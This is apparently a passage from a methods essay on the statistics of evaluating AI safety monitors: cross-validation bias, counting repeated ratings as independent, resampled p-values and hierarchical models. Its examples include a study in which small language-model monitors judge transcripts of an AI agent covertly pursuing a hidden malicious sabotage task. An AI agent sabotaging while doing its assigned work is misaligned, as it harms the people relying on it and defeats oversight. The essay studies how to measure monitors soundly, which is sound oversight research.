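Austin and colleagues tested three methods on random data, where an unbiased AUROC would average 0.5. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48, but logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Many probes use this kind of regression. If a probe's shuffled AUROCs had that mean and standard deviation, a real AUROC of 0.50 would be about two standard deviations above the mean, and a team that compared it with 0.5 would discard a probe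 that had probably detected a real signal.

Label shuffling gives a valid p-value in this situation, but the reported AUROC is still too low. The bias also affects the choice of settings. Austin and colleagues found that leave-one-out cross-validation favours penalties that are too weak, because a stronger penalty pulls predictions closer to the training average.

For each held-out example, they also remove a randomly chosen training example of the opposite class, which keeps the class balance of the training set constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. For four published medical classifiers, the gains were smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021. Leaving out one harmful and one harmless transcript together also keeps the balance constant when the classes are equal in size.

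As with any balanced folds, the team has to remake these pairs after each shuffle. Otherwise the bias would affect the shuffled runs but not the real one, and p could come out too low.

Some data contain both kinds of dependence. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a study of brain recordings from unresponsive patients, notes that the real chance level depends on the number of trials, the balance of labels and correlations over time. It describes shuffling the trial labels 100 times and running a full cross-validation for each shuffle. This procedure reproduces the effects of trial number and label balance, but it reproduces correlations over time only if the shuffles take the order of the trials into account.

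*Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures*, a study of pain after surgery, used several brain scans from each person. Its cross-validation left out all of one person's scans at a time, and its permutation test shuffled the labels 1,000 times at the level of the person. Rerunning the cross-validation after each shuffle accounts for the shared training data, and shuffling by person accounts for the repeated scans.

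### One prompt and 400 test cases

A monitor that learns from labeled examples in its prompt has only one training set. Even if the team tests it on 400 new cases, shuffling those cases' labels tests only that prompt. That is enough if the team will deploy exactly that prompt, but not if it wants to judge the method.

Bengio and Grandvalet also distinguish the error of one trained model from the expected error of a learning method over many training sets. In one simulation, they trained on ten independent training sets and tested on ten independent test sets. The usual variance estimate, which treats all test errors as independent, was far too low for judging the method, even with large samples.

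Suppose the monitor's scores on the 400 cases have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of their average is 0.4/√400 = 0.02. If the average also varies from one set of examples to another with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for the method is

√(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.054.

With 4,000 test cases, the standard error would still be 0.050. The team should redraw the examples instead. If it draws ten independent sets and uses each to score 40 of the 400 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.025 with the same number of model calls.

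Ten independent sets of four examples require 40 labeled transcripts. A team with only six harmful and six harmless transcripts can choose two of each in 225 ways, but those sets overlap. Redrawing them shows how much the result depends on which four of the twelve are chosen, but not how much it would change with a different twelve.

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested how the number of examples in a prompt affects accuracy. Five language models sorted 200 news articles into four topics, using prompts with zero, one, two, three, five or eight examples. The score was the average F1 across topics, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.052 compared with none (p = 0.12), and two examples raised Gemini Flash Lite's by 0.036 (p = 0.23). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting gains of 0.04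 to 0.05 would take about 700 articles.

They used a fixed selection of examples for each prompt, and they acknowledge that their scores describe "one particular prompt realization". With 700 articles, they could have shown more reliably that one particular eight-example prompt beats a prompt with no examples, but not that eight-example prompts generally do.

The fixed selection also makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of which examples were used. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 with no examples, 0.69 with one, 0.82 with two and 0.70 with three. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that it was sensitive to the particular examples. Prompts with fewer than four examples can't cover all four topics, which might have biased some models towards the topics included. Testing several different prompts with each number of examples would help separate these explanations.

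### Three monitors that discuss 25 transcripts

Because researchers can get more ratings from a language model at little cost, they can easily mistake repeated measurements for new evidence. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether weak monitors detect sabotage better after discussing a transcript. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and 50 transcripts of an AI agent doing office work. In 25 transcripts, the agent was also pursuing a hidden malicious task.

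Each of the three models rated each transcript six times for suspicious behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10, which gave 18 independent ratings per transcript. The researchers then formed six groups per transcript, each with one copy of each model. The members of each group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if they agreed on a rating. Each member then gave a new private rating.

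None of the harmless transcripts looked suspicious on average before or after discussion, so the researchers analysed only the 25 with sabotage. They measured error with the Brier score, and all four comparisons they reported favoured discussion.

| What the test compares | Observations counted | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled crowds of 18 ratings and of 6 group ratings | Resamples | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 4.30 |
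| Each model's rating before and after discussion | 450 ratings | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Each group's rating and the average of its members' first ratings | 149 groups | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.30 |
| Average errors on each transcript | 25 transcripts | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 |

For the first comparison, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeatedly drew random crowds from their existing ratings and computed each crowd's error. They then ran a Mann–Whitney test that counted each crowd as an observation, so the p-value depends on how many crowds they drew. If the errors of the two kinds of crowd don't overlap, the same ratings give a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with 20 crowds of each kind, 2 × 10⁻⁸³ with 250, and less than 10⁻⁶⁵⁰ with 2,000.

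The paper's other experiments fit this explanation. They covered 14 photographs, 100 conference papers and 44 football forecasts, yet the test statistic z was always between 19.1 and 19.4. With 250 crowds of each kind and no overlap between the two kinds' scores, z is 19.35, so the tests probably used about 250 of each.

The second comparison counts each model's rating separately, but 417 of the 447 ratings given after the discussion exactly matched the group's agreed value. The test therefore counts most group decisions three times, once for each member.

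Comparing groups avoids this, but six groups discussed each transcript, and an unusually clear case of sabotage could help all six. The results from the 149 groups that reached agreement (one did not) are therefore not independent. The design effect applies here, with the groups that discussed the same transcript forming one cluster.

The last comparison counts each transcript once. Discussion reduced the error on 19 of the 25 transcripts, and the p-value is almost the same as for the 149 groups. Averaging over a transcript's six groups removes much of the random variation between discussions, which makes the gain on each transcript clearer. A two-sided sign test, which ignores the sizes of the gains, would give p = 0.015 if the other six transcripts all got worse.

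The researchers' own transcript-level analysis therefore supports their finding. They also acknowledge that drawing more ratings would make any real difference as significant as they liked, and they base their claims on the comparisons paired by item. The first p-value, 10⁻⁸³, is misleading mainly to a reader who takes it as a measure of how certain the result is.

Even a test that counts transcripts can't show whether discussion would help with other agents, because all 50 transcripts came from one agent, Claude Sonnet 4, and all the sabotage came from one experimental condition. The same three models did all the rating, and Claude Haiku's ratings alone were about as accurate as those of the discussing groups. A general increase in suspicion probably doesn't explain the monitors' lower error, since the highest average rating of a harmless transcript rose only from 2.7 to 2.8, but it would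 also have reduced the error because the analysis covered only sabotage.

Resampling can inflate effect sizes as well as significance. Cohen's d divides a difference in averages by the spread of single observations. In the first comparison, d is 4.30 because each observation is an average over a whole crowd, and these averages vary much less than single ratings. Dwivedi and Soni probably made a similar mistake. They report d = 1.70 for Gemini's gain of 0.036, but an effect that large across 200 articles would give a p-value near zero, and theirs was 0.23. Dividing the gain by the standard errors implied by their bootstrap intervals gives about 1.8, so they seem to have used the spread of the bootstrap resamples rather than of the articles.

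Resampling can show how uncertain a result is if it resamples the right units. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight language models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt when asked two to five times. The ranking used 22 prompts, and Sarkar resampled whole prompts to see how often each model kept its rank. The two worst models kept theirs in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the four in the middle in 27% to 48%, and the two best in 68%. Asking each model more times, like running one scenario more times, would have added no information about how the models compare on other prompts.

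The top model completed only three prompts and scored 0.96, while a newer version completed six and scored 0.70. Both scored 1.00 on the two prompts they had in common, so the gap came entirely from prompts that only one of them had completed.

### Predicting a number from part of itself

The same observations can also be counted twice, once in the predictor and once in the outcome it is meant to predict. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) studied language models that rank candidates, such as films to recommend. The models' rankings change with the order in which the prompt lists the candidates, and "permutation" in the title refers to this order, not to a permutation test. Du measured how much a ranking changed between two orders and asked whether this predicted how much it would change across four orders.

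The four experiments combined two language models with two datasets, and each used 339 or 1,113 lists. The correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.281 when all four orders were new, and from 0.600 to 0.718 when the four included the original two.

The overlap accounts for much of the increase. Let V₂(A) be the variation between the two original orders, V₂(B) the variation between two others, and μ_A and μ_B the average rankings of each pair. The variation over all four is

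V₄ = ½V₂(A) + ½V₂(B) + ¼‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Half of the predictor is therefore part of the target. If V₂(A) and V₂(B) were unrelated and had equal variances, and the last term were constant, the correlation between V₂(A) and V₄ would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the predictor would contain no information about new orders. The last term can vary in the opposite direction, so the formula doesn't guarantee a positive correlation, and Du had to measure the effect.

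Subtracting the original pair's own contribution from the target lowered the correlations to between 0.167 and 0.509 but didn't solve the problem. The remaining terms still used the two original rankings, and only completely new orders avoid that overlap.

A permutation test would not have detected the overlap. Shuffling breaks the built-in relation along with any real one, as it does with the luminosities of gamma-ray bursts, so a correlation of 0.6 would have a tiny p-value whether it came from the overlap or from a real relation.

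A team choosing transcripts for human review could make this mistake by scoring each transcript twice, flagging the ones whose scores differ most, and then checking the flags against the variation over ten scores that include the first two. The check should use only the other eight. Using one language model to both label and monitor the transcripts has the same effect as other systematic labeling errors, because its consistent misjudgments appear in both the labels and the scores.

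### Bayesian and hierarchical models

Permutation tests produce p-values, but a team often needs an estimate of its monitor's performance and of the uncertainty in that estimate. The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue against using it for small evaluations. If a monitor catches all six harmful transcripts, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives its detection rate of 100% a standard error of zero, even though the monitor could still miss other harmful transcripts.

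A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each detection rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, six catches out of six give a 95% probability that the rate is above 0.05^(1/7), or 65%. This is close to the exact confidence limit of 61%, and neither calculation needs a large sample.

With so few cases, the prior strongly affects the result. A team that believes its monitors usually catch about 90% of harmful transcripts might choose a prior equivalent to having already seen eight catches and no misses. The lower limit then rises to 82%, although the test still has only six cases. The team should report its prior and show how the result changes with other reasonable priors.

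Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike a high p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no difference. In their football experiment, the models' group forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market's prices (p = 0.26). The data were 3.6 times as probable under no difference as under the alternative. The factor rose to 6.8 with a prior that gave large differences more weight under the alternative, because the data did not show such differences.

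A Bayesian analysis does not automatically account for repeated measurements. If it treats 216 ratings of twelve transcripts as independent, it will be as overconfident as any other method that does so. A hierarchical model avoids this by giving each source of variation its own term, for example

score = average + transcript effect + example-set effect + rater effect + error.

The model assumes that the effects of different transcripts come from one distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread. It does the same for example sets and raters. More ratings of the same transcript then reduce the uncertainty about that transcript, but not about how much transcripts differ. The model can also handle data in which some raters have seen only some transcripts, which would be awkward to shuffle. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same terms usually go into a logistic regression.

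These advantages depend on assumptions that a permutation test doesn't need, such as normally distributed effects and interchangeable raters. Those assumptions may not hold. For example, three copies of one language model will probably share more errors than three different models. The simple formula also assumes that an example set helps or harms every transcript equally, unless the team adds a term for particular combinations of example set and transcript.

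The estimate of variation at each level is also imprecise when the team tests few units at that level. Suppose the team tests two sets of examples and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the effects are normal and the team has measured each average precisely, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.02 to 1.6, so a Bayesian estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior. With ten sets and the same observed standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.034 to 0.091.
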